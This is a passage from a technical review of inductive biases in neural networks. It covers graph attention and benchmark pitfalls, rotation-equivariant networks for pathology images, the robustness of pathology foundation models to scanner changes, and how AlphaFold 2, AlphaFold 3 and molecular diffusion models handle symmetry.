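On practical benchmarks the difference was smaller. GATv2 beat GAT on all of them, but on a large graph of arXiv papers it reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for GCN. In predicting missing links, a version of GraphSAGE without attention did better than both GAT and GATv2. Brody and colleagues suspect that attention is most useful when nodes have many neighbours. They also report that Veličković agreed with their diagnosis and explained that he had designed GAT for the small datasets of 2017, in which the same nodes may have been important to every other node.

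### When ignoring the graph works better

A designer who is unsure whether a graph is relevant might include it anyway and expect training to discard it if it doesn't help. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, tested this with networks that have one set of weights for a node's own features and another for its neighbours' features. Training can remove the graph's influence on such a network by setting the neighbour weights to zero.

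In Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' first task, the correct label depended only on the sum of the node contents, and the edges were random. The network reached 94.5% accuracy with the edges and 97.5% without them. On the standard Enzymes dataset, one graph network scored 58.2%, while a model that treats the nodes as an unconnected set scored 64.2%. On Proteins, the graph network scored 73.1% and the set model 74.1%, a gap well within the variation between runs. The graph did help on a large dataset of molecules tested against HIV, where it raised the score from 69.5 to 78.2.

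The theory behind the first result is simple for a network with one linear layer. Write w₁ for the weights on a node's own contents and w₂ for those on its neighbours' contents. After adding up all the nodes, the output is

w₁ · Σᵢ xᵢ + w₂ · Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the content of node i and dᵢ the number of its neighbours. Suppose every node in the training graphs has exactly five neighbours. The second sum is then five times the first, so both contain the same information and either would do. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes, and this solution uses both sums, with w₂ = 5w₁. Each node's content therefore counts 1 + 5dᵢ times. In the training graphs this is 26 for every node, which does no harm. But in a star-shaped graph with one hub and 20 outer nodes, the hub counts 101 times and each outer node only 6 times, although the correct rule treats them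 all equally.

In the matching experiment, a network trained on graphs with five neighbours per node was 100% accurate on graphs with ten or fifteen, but 75.9% on stars. More data of the same kind would not fix the errors on stars. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues proved that, for some pairs of training and test graphs, the error stays at 25% or more even with unlimited training data. So a graph that has nothing to do with the answer can make a network fail under distribution shift, and high accuracy on familiar graphs does not rule this out.

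They reduced the problem by adding edges between poorly connected nodes, marked to distinguish them from the original edges. This raised the Proteins score from 73.1% to 75.5%, slightly above that of the model without a graph. The Proteins graph therefore probably contained useful information that the network had failed to extract. Their simplest advice is to always train a model without the edges as well.

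### Benchmarks that reward the wrong thing

That advice matters because researchers often judge graph networks on datasets where the graph may not be needed. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein et al., 2025) argues that many benchmark graphs are arbitrary. In popular traffic datasets, for example, someone has to choose how close two road sensors must be to count as connected. Citations are more natural edges, but a paper's wording may predict its topic better than its citations do. *Position* also criticises tiny datasets, inconsistent splits and comparisons with poorly tuned baselines, and recommends that every benchmark report how well a model does using only the node contents.

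Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, measured how common these problems are by using a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than another paper had already reported for it. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, a small and much-criticised dataset, every graph method scored worse than the best known network without a graph.

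Ritzert lists Pubmed among the datasets where methods that ignore the graph are competitive. This seems to contradict Veličković's result, but the two may be compatible. Veličković allowed only 60 labelled papers, and citations should help most when there are too few labels to learn from the text. Ritzert also acknowledges that his leaderboard can mix results from different test procedures. Still, his listing means that Veličković's finding that citations help when labels are scarce should not be taken to show that they help in general.

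The case for graphs is stronger in some applications. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey of twelve fields, reports that graph neural networks have brought real advances in drug discovery, weather forecasting and the detection of coordinated fraud. It also reports that their value varies sharply by field and that they sometimes only match a strong baseline.

### Distant nodes

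A graph network needs more layers to use information from more distant nodes, but adding layers can cause over-smoothing, in which the contents of different nodes become too similar to tell apart. Consider three nodes in a row that hold the values 1, 0 and 0, and let each repeatedly take the average of itself and its neighbours. After one round the values are 0.50, 0.33 and 0. After four they are 0.32, 0.29 and 0.25, so the first node's value is now close to the others. Attention alone does not prevent this, because any weighted average lies between the smallest and largest of the values being averaged. The learned tables W can counteract the effect, as can skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Veličković used skip connections in his protein network.

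Over-squashing is a different problem, which arises when a node needs information from far away. If every node has ten neighbours and the graph has no loops, 65,610 nodes lie exactly five edges from any given node. Their information must all fit into the same short list of numbers, which has 64 entries in the first layer of Veličković's citation network. If a node and its ten neighbours are weighted equally, the contribution of a node five edges away also shrinks by a factor of 11 at each step, to about six millionths of its original size. A network with enough layers to reach a distant node can therefore still make no practical use of it.

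Graph transformers let every node attend directly to every other, so information doesn't have to pass through intermediate nodes. They usually also take some extra input that describes the graph. Attending to every pair of nodes takes much more computation than attending only along edges. Pubmed, for example, has 44,338 citations but about 194 million pairs of papers. Transformers outperformed message-passing networks on early benchmarks for long-range tasks. According to Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, Tönshoff and colleagues later showed that poorly chosen settings for the message-passing networks had exaggerated the gap.

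Ritzert's more recent count does not show a clear winner either. Among datasets with results from at least five papers, message-passing networks hold the best score on 47.2% and graph transformers on 39.1%, and these shares have been stable for two years. Message passing does better at labelling nodes, while transformers are slightly better at labelling whole graphs. These are the best published scores, though, and some teams may have tuned their models much more than others, so the count can't show which architecture would win with equal tuning. It does show that message passing, which has the stronger built-in restriction, has remained competitive on common benchmarks.

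### False and missing edges

The order in which the nodes are listed cannot affect a graph network's result, but a change in the edges can. In the earlier example, with neighbours that score 2, 1 and 0, suppose a data error adds a fourth neighbour that scores 3. It receives a weight of 0.64, and the weight of the neighbour that scores 2 drops from 0.67 to 0.24. If the data instead lack the edge to that neighbour, the remaining two receive weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Equal weights would have limited the false neighbour to a quarter of the total weight. Attention can reduce that share further by giving false neighbours low scores, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

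Brody and colleagues added random false edges to two large graphs before training. Accuracy fell for every network as the number of false edges grew, and it fell faster for GAT than for GATv2. They suggest this is because GATv2 can detect a neighbour that doesn't fit a particular node, while GAT scores the two ends of an edge separately. Random errors are a fairly mild test. Shchur and colleagues cite a 2018 study of deliberate attacks by Zügner and colleagues, which found that small changes to the data can greatly alter a graph network's predictions. This is a serious weakness in fraud detection, for example, where the people under scrutiny can create some of the edges.

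### Attention weights as explanations

GAT assigns a weight to each neighbour. Veličković suggests that analysing these weights may help with interpretability, as it had in machine translation, and he plots them for Cora as lines of varying thickness. He does not claim that they show the network's reasons, for example that it classified a paper under genetics because of a particular citation.

Brody and colleagues proved that each GAT head ranks neighbours by their own contents, regardless of which node is the query. This is evidence against reading the attention weights as an explanation of the network's output. In one of their lookup graphs, all ten query nodes gave the most weight to the same key, although each needed a different one. The weights described part of what this faulty network computed, but they could not explain why one query should get a different answer from another. GATv2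 removes this particular obstacle by letting the ranking depend on the query.

In both versions, there are other obstacles to using the weights as explanations. A neighbour's contribution is its weight multiplied by its transformed contents, so a weight of 0.67 on a value of 0.1 adds 0.067 to the sum, while a weight of 0.09 on a value of 5 adds 0.45. With several heads and layers, a neighbour can also affect the result by many routes, and a plot that adds up the weights over all heads, like the one for Cora, hides these differences. Veličković's control experiment suggests that the weights may leave out most of what matters, at least for the proteins. A network with equal weights, which would offer no explanation, still scored 0.934, compared with 0.973 for the network with learned weights.

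A direct test would be to delete the neighbour with the highest attention weight and check whether the prediction changes more than when a low-weight neighbour is deleted. Until a network passes this test on the data being studied, its attention weights are better treated as intermediate values in the calculation than as reasons for the result.

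## Rotation-symmetric image networks in medical diagnosis

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of stained tissue, which hospitals can scan into digital images. A slice has no correct orientation, so rotating its image should not change the diagnosis. Ordinary convolutional networks don't guarantee this, because convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (Veeling, Linmans et al., 2018) found that the predictions of such networks fluctuated erratically across rotated and mirrored copies of tissue images. Group convolution prevents this for certain rotations by making every layer equivariant to them.

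### Group convolution for quarter turns

Cohen and Welling introduced group convolutions in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2016). A group convolution for quarter turns slides each filter, a small grid of weights, across the image at rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The four rotated copies share the same weights and produce four maps of how strongly each patch matches the filter, where an ordinary convolution produces one.

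A 3×3 filter with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right column scores 3 on a patch with 1s in the right column and 0s elsewhere. Copies of the filter turned anticlockwise by 90, 180 and 270 degrees score 0, −3 and 0. If the patch is turned anticlockwise by 90 degrees, its column of 1s becomes the top row and the four scores become 0, 3, 0 and −3, the same numbers moved along by one place. Across a whole image, each of the four filters produces a map of scores. When the image turns by 90 degrees, the maps turn with it and change places in a cycle.

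The next layer has to take this cycle into account. Its filters have four planes of weights, one for each incoming map. One of them might detect a corner by combining an edge that is bright on the right with a nearby edge that is bright at the top. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the signs of that corner appear in the next maps along, at turned positions. To make the turned copy of the filter, the layer therefore turns each plane by 90 degrees and moves it to the next place in the cycle. Leaving out the sum over different features, Cohen and Welling write this as

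[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σₕ f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h),

where f is the input, ψ is the filter, and g and h each stand for a position together with an orientation. If they stand for positions alone, this is ordinary convolution. The output again consists of four maps that turn and change places with the image, so the next layer can work in the same way.

To get a single answer, the network ends by taking the maximum or average over the four orientations and all positions. In the example, the maximum is 3 before and after the turn. Combining orientations too early loses information. Cohen and Welling trained networks on 10,000 handwritten digits at random angles and tested them on 50,000 more. The ordinary network misclassified 5.03% and the group-convolution network 2.28%. A version that took the maximum over orientations after every layer misclassified 3.21%, which fits their argument that later layers need the relative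 orientations of features.

Group convolution requires more computation than ordinary convolution. Because each filter has four planes, Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights about the same. Each layer then has twice as many input maps and twice as many output maps, so it does about four times as much arithmetic. Adding mirror images gives eight orientations and raises the factor to about eight.

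### Where the symmetry stops being exact

A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square image exactly onto another pixel. After a turn of 30 degrees, most pixels fall between grid points, so software has to estimate the new values from neighbouring pixels. The network also has no copy of its filters at 30 degrees. In *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues (2020) likewise guarantee invariance only for a discrete set of rotations.

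*Equi-ViT* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how rotating an image affects a network's accuracy. The networks were trained on 100,000 upright images of colorectal tissue and tested on images rotated in steps of 10 degrees. An ordinary convolutional network was 93.7% accurate on upright images but averaged 87.3% over all angles, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. A network built for a discrete set of rotations averaged 92.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The most stable network averaged 95.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Its filters consist of concentric rings, which look the same at every angle, although a single filter of this kind can't detect the direction of an edge. None of the networks was trained on rotated copies of the images, which puts the ordinary network at a disadvantage.

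Downsampling can break a network's rotation symmetry even for quarter turns. Networks often shrink their feature maps by keeping every second pixel. In a row of six pixels, this might keep the first, third and fifth. After a half turn, the same rule keeps the original sixth, fourth and second, so the following layers receive different values. In a row of seven, it keeps the same four pixels before and after the turn. The symmetry can therefore depend on whether a map's width is odd or even.

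Image borders also cause errors, as *HexaConv* (2018) notes for shifted images. Many networks pad the image with zeros, which changes the result for tissue near the edge, so Veeling and colleagues left out this padding. Rotating a square image by 45 degrees also moves about 17% of its area out of the frame.

### Tumours in lymph nodes and nodules in lungs

Veeling and colleagues tested group convolution on Camelyon16, a set of 400 lymph node slides used for detecting metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body). They also cut the slides into 327,680 small patches to make a second dataset, PatchCamelyon. They compared a network with all eight orientations against an ordinary one with a similar number of weights.

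On PatchCamelyon, the ordinary network reached 87.6% accuracy, and training it with rotated and mirrored copies of the images raised this to 88.1%. The group-convolution network reached 89.8%. Augmentation therefore closed only 0.5 points of the 2.2-point gap, at least for these small networks of about 125,000 weights.

The FROC score, used for whole slides, averages the share of tumours found at several fixed rates of false alarms. The ordinary network in this comparison also used data augmentation.

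| Share of training slides | Ordinary network | Group convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| 25% | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| 12.5% | 55.4 | 60.7 |

The group-convolutional network trained on half the slides nearly matched the ordinary network trained on all of them. But the scores are very uncertain because there were only 130 test slides. With all the training slides, the confidence intervals were 72.1 to 90.3 for the ordinary network and 75.5 to 91.5 for the group-convolutional one. Veeling and colleagues reported that the gap between the two networks grows as training slides become scarcer, but in the table it first shrinks and is clearly larger only in the last row.

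Winkels and Cohen (2018), in *3D G-CNNs for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, reported a much larger reduction in the training data needed. Lung nodules are small growths that may be cancerous. Other software first marks candidate nodules on a CT scan, and the network then decides which are real. Winkels and Cohen trained networks on 30 to 30,000 candidates from a screening trial and tested them on 8,582 from a separate collection made with a wide range of scanners. All the networks were trained with the same augmentation, including random rotations, and had a similar number of weights. The table gives the FROC score on a scale from 0 to 1.

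| Training examples | Ordinary 3D network | 8 rotations of a square-based box | 24 rotations of a cube | Cube rotations and reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.252 | 0.398 | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| 300 | 0.550 | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| 3,000 | 0.791 | 0.849 | 0.830 | 0.850 |
| 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.869 |

Winkels and Cohen claim that a network with group convolution does about as well as an ordinary network trained on ten times as much data. This is roughly right for the network that uses the rotations of a cube, which scored 0.562 with 30 examples, compared with 0.550 for the ordinary network with 300. With 3,000 examples, the cube network scored 0.830, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.843 with 30,000. The claim fails for the network that uses the rotations of a box, trained on 30 examples. As the data-saving theorems would suggest, the absolute advantage over an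 ordinary network trained on the same amount of data shrinks as the data grows, from 0.31 to 0.03 for the cube network.

The difference was larger for nodules that radiologists suspected of being malignant. Winkels and Cohen trained each network on 30,000 examples and took the 250 real nodules it rated most likely to be nodules. The ordinary network's 250 included 31 of the 129 suspicious nodules, while each group-convolution network's 250 included between 61 and 77. It is unclear why the symmetry should help more with suspicious nodules, since none of the networks learned to predict malignancy.

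### The vision transformer

Other researchers were meanwhile removing most of the structure built into convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presents the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, typically 16×16 pixels, and lets every patch attend to every other. The model has to learn from data which patches are next to each other, and its attention layers are not equivariant to shifts.

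Vision transformers trained on 1.3 million images were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size. After pre-training on 303 million images, the largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. A large convolutional network pre-trained on the same images reached 87.54% and took about four times as much computation to train. The best convolutional network of the time reached 88.4% to 88.5%, with about five times the transformer's computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias", though they acknowledged that differences in training procedure may also have affected the amount of computation needed.

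A network without a built-in symmetry can still learn it. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how well 410 trained image classifiers had done so. Their measure of equivariance error is based on how fast the output changes as the input begins to shift, rotate or shear. They square this rate and average it over many images, so an exactly invariant classifier would score zero.

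Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference in equivariance error between convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy. More accurate models had lower equivariance error, and larger models, more data and better training methods reduced it more than an anti-aliasing filter did. The researchers traced much of the remaining error to aliasing in components that both kinds of network share, such as the nonlinear function σ, which can create detail too fine for the pixel grid.

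This is evidence that building in shift symmetry has little lasting effect on how shift-equivariant a trained network is, but weaker evidence against group convolution. On the rotated digits, Gruver and colleagues' pre-trained transformer misclassified 1.14%, half the error of Cohen and Welling's original network. A later rotation-equivariant network misclassified 0.68% without the transformer's large-scale pre-training. Gruver and colleagues also found that equivariance error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on unfamiliar kinds of images, including tissue slides. Learned symmetry may therefore be weaker on images from a new source.

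Transformers also scored lower than the ordinary convolutional network on the colorectal images, where Chen, Du and colleagues trained every network from scratch. A standard vision transformer averaged 83.1% over all angles, compared with 87.3% for the convolutional network. Processing the patches with ring filters raised the transformer's average to 86.8%, with much less variation between angles.

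### Pathology foundation models and turned images

Researchers can now avoid much of this shortage of labelled data by using pathology foundation models, which are large networks, mostly vision transformers, that learn without labels from millions of small image tiles cut from slides. The model turns each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers train a small classifier on the embeddings.

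Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, tested twelve pathology foundation models on tiles from 363 kidney cancer slides. They rotated each tile in steps of 15 degrees and checked how many of its ten nearest neighbours, the tiles with the most similar embeddings, stayed the same. On average, 85% of neighbours stayed the same for PathDino, the most stable model, but only 53% for Virchow. Models trained with rotated copies of images were significantly more stable. Some of the variation may come from the test rather than the models, because the results were worst around 45 degrees and the other diagonal angles, where rotation changes the corners of a tile.

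A change in the embedding matters clinically only if it changes the result. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in nine pathology models and six general-purpose image models. They compared each model's prediction from a single view with its average prediction over all eight quarter turns and mirror images, a method called test-time augmentation. The gain in accuracy from averaging indicates how much the asymmetric part of a model's output was reducing accuracy.

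On a dataset with 31 tissue classes, averaging raised accuracy by 1.98 points for the general-purpose models but only 0.50 points for the pathology models. The pathology models gained less because their embeddings usually lay further from the boundary between two classes, so rotating the tile rarely moved them across it. They had not learned the symmetry better, since their embeddings were about as sensitive to rotation as those of the general-purpose models. The same model could therefore be less stable on a harder task.

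Averaging over eight views takes eight times as much computation, but Chen, Foit and colleagues found that averaging only for uncertain predictions, about 13% of tiles, kept most of the gain. The gains on single tiles did not carry over to classifying whole slides. Building the symmetry into a foundation model might still make pre-training more efficient, which their experiment did not test. But making the model's final predictions invariant would on average improve accuracy very little.

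### New scanners, stains and hospitals

Laboratories stain tissue differently, and scanners record it differently. Foundation models are much too sensitive to these differences. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models with a robustness index that compares how strongly biological features and confounding ones, such as the hospital, influence the embeddings. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), biological features had more influence than confounding ones in only one model, and only slightly. For all but one model, a classifier could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy.

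Because hospitals treat different patients, most of the cancer slides in a training set may come from one hospital. A classifier can then learn that hospital's colours instead of the signs of cancer. De Jong and colleagues found that classification errors were related to other images from the same hospital rather than random.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a larger study by Kömen and colleagues, in which 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 for robustness and none was fully robust. Standardising the colours and statistically correcting the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which used a different measure, ranked 20 models in a similar order on three benchmarks, so robustness may be useful for choosing a model.

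Additional training raised the average robustness index of ten pathology foundation models from 0.72 to 0.87 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), and also improved their performance on other tasks. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) compared scans of the same tissue from five scanners and trained a correction for the differences. The correction brought the embeddings from different scanners 16.3% to 38.5% closer together, so most of the difference remained.

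It is less clear whether larger models and datasets will solve the problem. Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. But *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study of the same slides scanned on different machines, in which neither model size nor the scale of pre-training reliably predicted robustness. In that study, the models' ability to rank cases stayed largely stable, but their calibration shifted, so the same stated probability no longer corresponded to the same actual risk. Suppose a hospital sends every slide with a cancer probability above 50% for urgent review. If a new scanner lowers every probability without changing the ranking, the hospital will miss some urgent cases.

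### Which risks rotation symmetry removes

An exactly symmetric network gives the same diagnosis when software turns a stored image by 90 degrees. The guarantee is weaker when a technician removes the glass slide and scans it again, because the tissue may be turned by 88 degrees and shifted by a fraction of a pixel, and the software may cut it into tiles at different places. The network will probably still be more stable than an ordinary one, but its diagnosis can change because none of these changes is an exact quarter turn.

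When labelled examples are scarce, the symmetry also reduces the risk of missed tumours and false alarms, as the lung results show most clearly. It cannot protect against a new scanner or stain in the same way, because designers do not know exactly how these will change an image. A hospital that replaces its scanner therefore needs to retest the network and its probability thresholds on the hospital's own slides, even if the network is perfectly symmetric.

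## AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3: a symmetry built in and then removed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Like a tissue slice, it has no correct orientation, but it can turn by any angle about any axis. Software that predicts the shape should therefore work equally well in every orientation. DeepMind built this symmetry into the part of AlphaFold 2 that places the atoms. AlphaFold 3 does not have this symmetry built in, yet it is more accurate and predicts more kinds of molecule.

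AlphaFold 2 fits the argument that built-in structure helps when data are scarce. Biologists knew billions of protein sequences, but experiments had determined the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (Å) in a blind test in 2020, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Jumper and colleagues credit a "physical and geometric inductive bias" with helping the network learn efficiently from so few examples.

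### The table of residue pairs

AlphaFold 2 takes as input a protein's sequence of amino acids, called residues, and an alignment of related sequences, mostly from other species. Two positions that tend to change together across the related sequences are probably close together in the folded protein. The first stage of the network has 48 blocks that update the alignment and a table of residue pairs. The table holds a list of numbers zᵢⱼ for every pair of residues i and j, so it has 147,456 entries for a protein with 384 residues.

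The entries have to be consistent with one another if they are to describe a single shape. If residue A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates the table in triangles. In simplified form, one of these updates is

zᵢⱼ′ = zᵢⱼ + Σₖ a(zᵢₖ) b(zⱼₖ),

where a and b are learned functions. Every third residue k contributes to the entry for i and j through the other two sides of the triangle. A second kind of triangle update uses attention. Jumper and colleagues found that either kind alone gave accurate structures and that the combination was better.

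AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, points out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that the network does not impose the triangle inequality on the entries as either a hard or a soft constraint. Geometry determines which entries exchange information, and the network learns how to use that information. The main drawback is the amount of computation. A protein with 384 residues has about 57 million combinations of i, j and k, and doubling its length multiplies that number by eight.

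### Invariant point attention

The second stage turns this information into positions. It treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, which together make up its frame Tᵢ. All residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and eight rounds of updates move them into place.

In each round, the residues exchange information through invariant point attention. Like graph attention, it calculates a score for each pair, but part of the score depends on where the residues are. Residue i produces a query point qᵢ and residue j a key point kⱼ, each in coordinates measured from its own frame. The layer converts both points to shared coordinates and subtracts from the score an amount proportional to

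‖Tᵢqᵢ − Tⱼkⱼ‖².

The actual layer sums this over several pairs of points. The score is highest when the points nearly coincide, which favours residues that are close in space.

Suppose we rotate and shift the whole protein by a transformation g. Every frame Tᵢ becomes gTᵢ, so the distance becomes ‖gTᵢqᵢ − gTⱼkⱼ‖. Rotations and shifts preserve distances, so the score stays the same whatever the network has learned. The layer then converts the information each residue receives back into that residue's own coordinates and moves the residue relative to its own frame. The layer therefore imposes equivariance as a hard constraint, meaning that the predicted structure always rotates and shifts with the protein.

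The constraint does not guarantee a physically possible structure. AlphaFold 2 lets neighbouring residues separate while it moves them, which makes it easier to adjust all parts of the chain at once. A penalty late in training discourages broken links, and a separate physics program repairs any that remain after prediction. Jumper and colleagues found that this repair removed impossible geometry but did not make the predictions more accurate.

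### Removing invariant point attention from AlphaFold 2

Before the AlphaFold 2 paper appeared, Dauparas and Fuchs (2020) wrote in *AlphaFold 2 & Equivariance* that the symmetric module had likely contributed to the network's success. Jumper and colleagues later published ablations, in which they trained versions of the network with one or more components removed. AlQuraishi was shocked by how little accuracy fell without invariant point attention. The version without it calculates the structure directly from a list of numbers for each residue, and has to produce the whole protein in some particular orientation.

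The result depended on recycling, in which AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back through the network up to three more times. In AlQuraishi's reading of the ablations, removing either invariant point attention or recycling made little difference, but removing both reduced accuracy considerably. He concluded that the two can partly replace each other. He considered invariant point attention more efficient because it has only eight layers, which share one set of weights, while recycling repeats all 48 blocks. A commenter on his post disagreed about recycling and thought the published chart showed a large drop without it.

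Removing both did the most damage for proteins with few known relatives, possibly because an alignment with few sequences contains less information about the shape, so the network has to work out more of it in later steps. Jumper and colleagues tracked the predicted structure from block to block. The network found the final structure of LmrP within the first few blocks, but for ORF8, a very difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging the structure through nearly all of them.

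These ablations do not isolate the effect of the symmetry, because removing invariant point attention also removes the preference for nearby residues and the calculations on three-dimensional positions. But if guaranteed symmetry had been essential, accuracy should have fallen sharply without the module, even with recycling.

### The diffusion module in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2's rigid frames suit amino acids, which share a common backbone, but are awkward for arbitrary molecules. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, also found that simplifying AlphaFold 2's second stage reduced accuracy only slightly. They replaced that stage with a diffusion module.

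During training, this module learns to predict the known coordinates of the atoms after random noise has been added to them. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. At high noise levels it has to work out the overall arrangement of the atoms, and at low levels it has to correct local details such as the angles between bonds.

The module works directly on the coordinates and has no equivariant layers. Abramson and colleagues instead use data augmentation, rotating and shifting the structures at random during training. In the first stage of training, each step uses 48 noisy copies of each example. They report that the architecture needs no built-in invariance or equivariance to rotations and shifts of the whole molecule, and that they left both out to simplify the architecture.

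AlphaFold 3 gave up the geometric symmetry but kept the relational structure in the pair table, whose 48 blocks of processing are largely unchanged. The table describes relations between parts of the molecule, so it does not depend on the molecule's orientation in the way that raw coordinates do.

Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with bound small molecules, and counted a prediction as correct if the small molecule was within 2 Å of its true position on average. AlphaFold 3 did much better than Vina, a standard docking program, even though only Vina received information from the solved structure. It also outperformed an extended version of AlphaFold 2 on single proteins and on protein complexes. The improvement was especially large for antibodies, although that comparison needed 1,000 runs of each model per complex instead of the usual five.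 On RNA, AlphaFold 3 did better than the automated methods but worse than the best entry that had help from human experts.

The results show that a network can predict these structures very accurately without enforced rotation symmetry. Abramson and colleagues also changed the training data, simplified the processing of the alignment and switched to diffusion, so we can't conclude that removing the symmetry improved accuracy.

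### Shapes of small molecules

Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion for small molecules in *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*. A small molecule can twist about some of its bonds, and chemists call the resulting low-energy shapes conformers. GeoDiff and Torsional Diffusion were two earlier methods for generating them. GeoDiff used an equivariant graph network. Torsional Diffusion predicted only the twist angles, but it relied on hand-written rules to find the rotatable bonds, and these rules can fail for complex molecules.

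Wang, Elhag and colleagues trained a general-purpose transformer to generate the coordinates by diffusion, without enforcing rotation symmetry or modelling the angles. The network still receives the molecule's graph, but only as an input. Each atom gets a list of numbers calculated from the pattern of bonds, and atoms close together in the graph tend to get similar numbers. In a chain of three atoms, for example, one set of these numbers is proportional to 1, 0 and −1, so the numbers for bonded atoms differ less than those for the two ends. Training determines how the network uses this information.

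The model outperformed strong earlier methods, and its lead grew as the model got larger. Wang, Elhag and colleagues suggest that this may be a "bitter lesson" for the field, in Sutton's sense. They also explain why generating shapes may need less symmetry than other tasks. A model that estimates a shape's probability should give the same answer in every orientation, but a model that generates shapes can produce them in any orientation, because orientation doesn't affect the chemistry.

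As with AlphaFold 3, the competing methods differed in more than symmetry, so the results don't show that removing symmetry caused the lead. Showing that would take controlled comparisons at several model sizes.

### More training steps or harmless errors

Joshi, who was then writing a doctoral thesis on molecular modelling, proposed two reasons why diffusion models do well without the symmetry. The first, given in his essay *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, is speed. Current graphics processors are designed for large, dense matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's computation. The best equivariant networks use more complicated operations and can be orders of magnitude slower, so a transformer completes many more training steps in the same time.

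Joshi's other reason is that the noisy structures in the middle of the diffusion process are not physically meaningful. It may therefore do no harm if the network treats one of them differently after a rotation, as long as it produces a plausible molecule either way. He thinks built-in symmetry is still useful for predicting a molecule's properties or simulating its motion.

He also reports an objection from Erik Bekkers, whose group found that equivariant diffusion networks scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of weights. Joshi replied that computation or training time is a more practical basis for comparison, but accepted that the best choice may depend on the problem.

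Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) provide a way to test both reasons in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*. They rotate a molecule, run the network and rotate its output back. The result is the same for every rotation only if the network is exactly equivariant. As in Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem, the squared error then splits into the error of the average result and the variance around that average. The variance is the loss due to imperfect symmetry.

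Suppose the correct value of one coordinate is 1.5, and the network gives 0.9 for half of the rotations and 1.1 for the other half. The average output is 1.0, which has a squared error of 0.25, and the variance across rotations is 0.01. Imperfect symmetry therefore accounts for 0.01 of the total loss of 0.26, or about 4%.

Shen and colleagues measured this share in three networks without enforced equivariance. In a network that predicts forces on atoms, the share fell to 0.1% within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, which took minutes. The early fall was just as fast with 500 training examples. In a network that removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules, the share fell from 80% to about 2% over a similar number of steps, but had risen to between 5% and 10% after 50,000 steps. Shen and colleagues found that gradient descent learned the symmetry more easily than the main task because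 the loss surface for the symmetry error was smoother.

These results support Joshi's argument about speed. If 5% of a network's loss comes from imperfect symmetry, making the network exactly symmetric and changing nothing else would reduce the loss by only 5%, and Shen and colleagues cite estimates that equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower. Their experiments measure the extra loss from having to learn the symmetry, but they did not train equivariant networks for comparison, so the results don't show which kind of network would reach the lower loss in a given time.

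Joshi's argument about noise has less support. If a network benefits from ignoring the symmetry where it matters least, its largest symmetry errors should be in the noisiest structures. In the third network, Proteína, which generates protein backbones by a process similar to diffusion, the largest errors were in nearly complete structures. After a million training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for 0.04% of its loss on pure noise, about 6% nine-tenths of the way to a finished structure, and 3% near the end.

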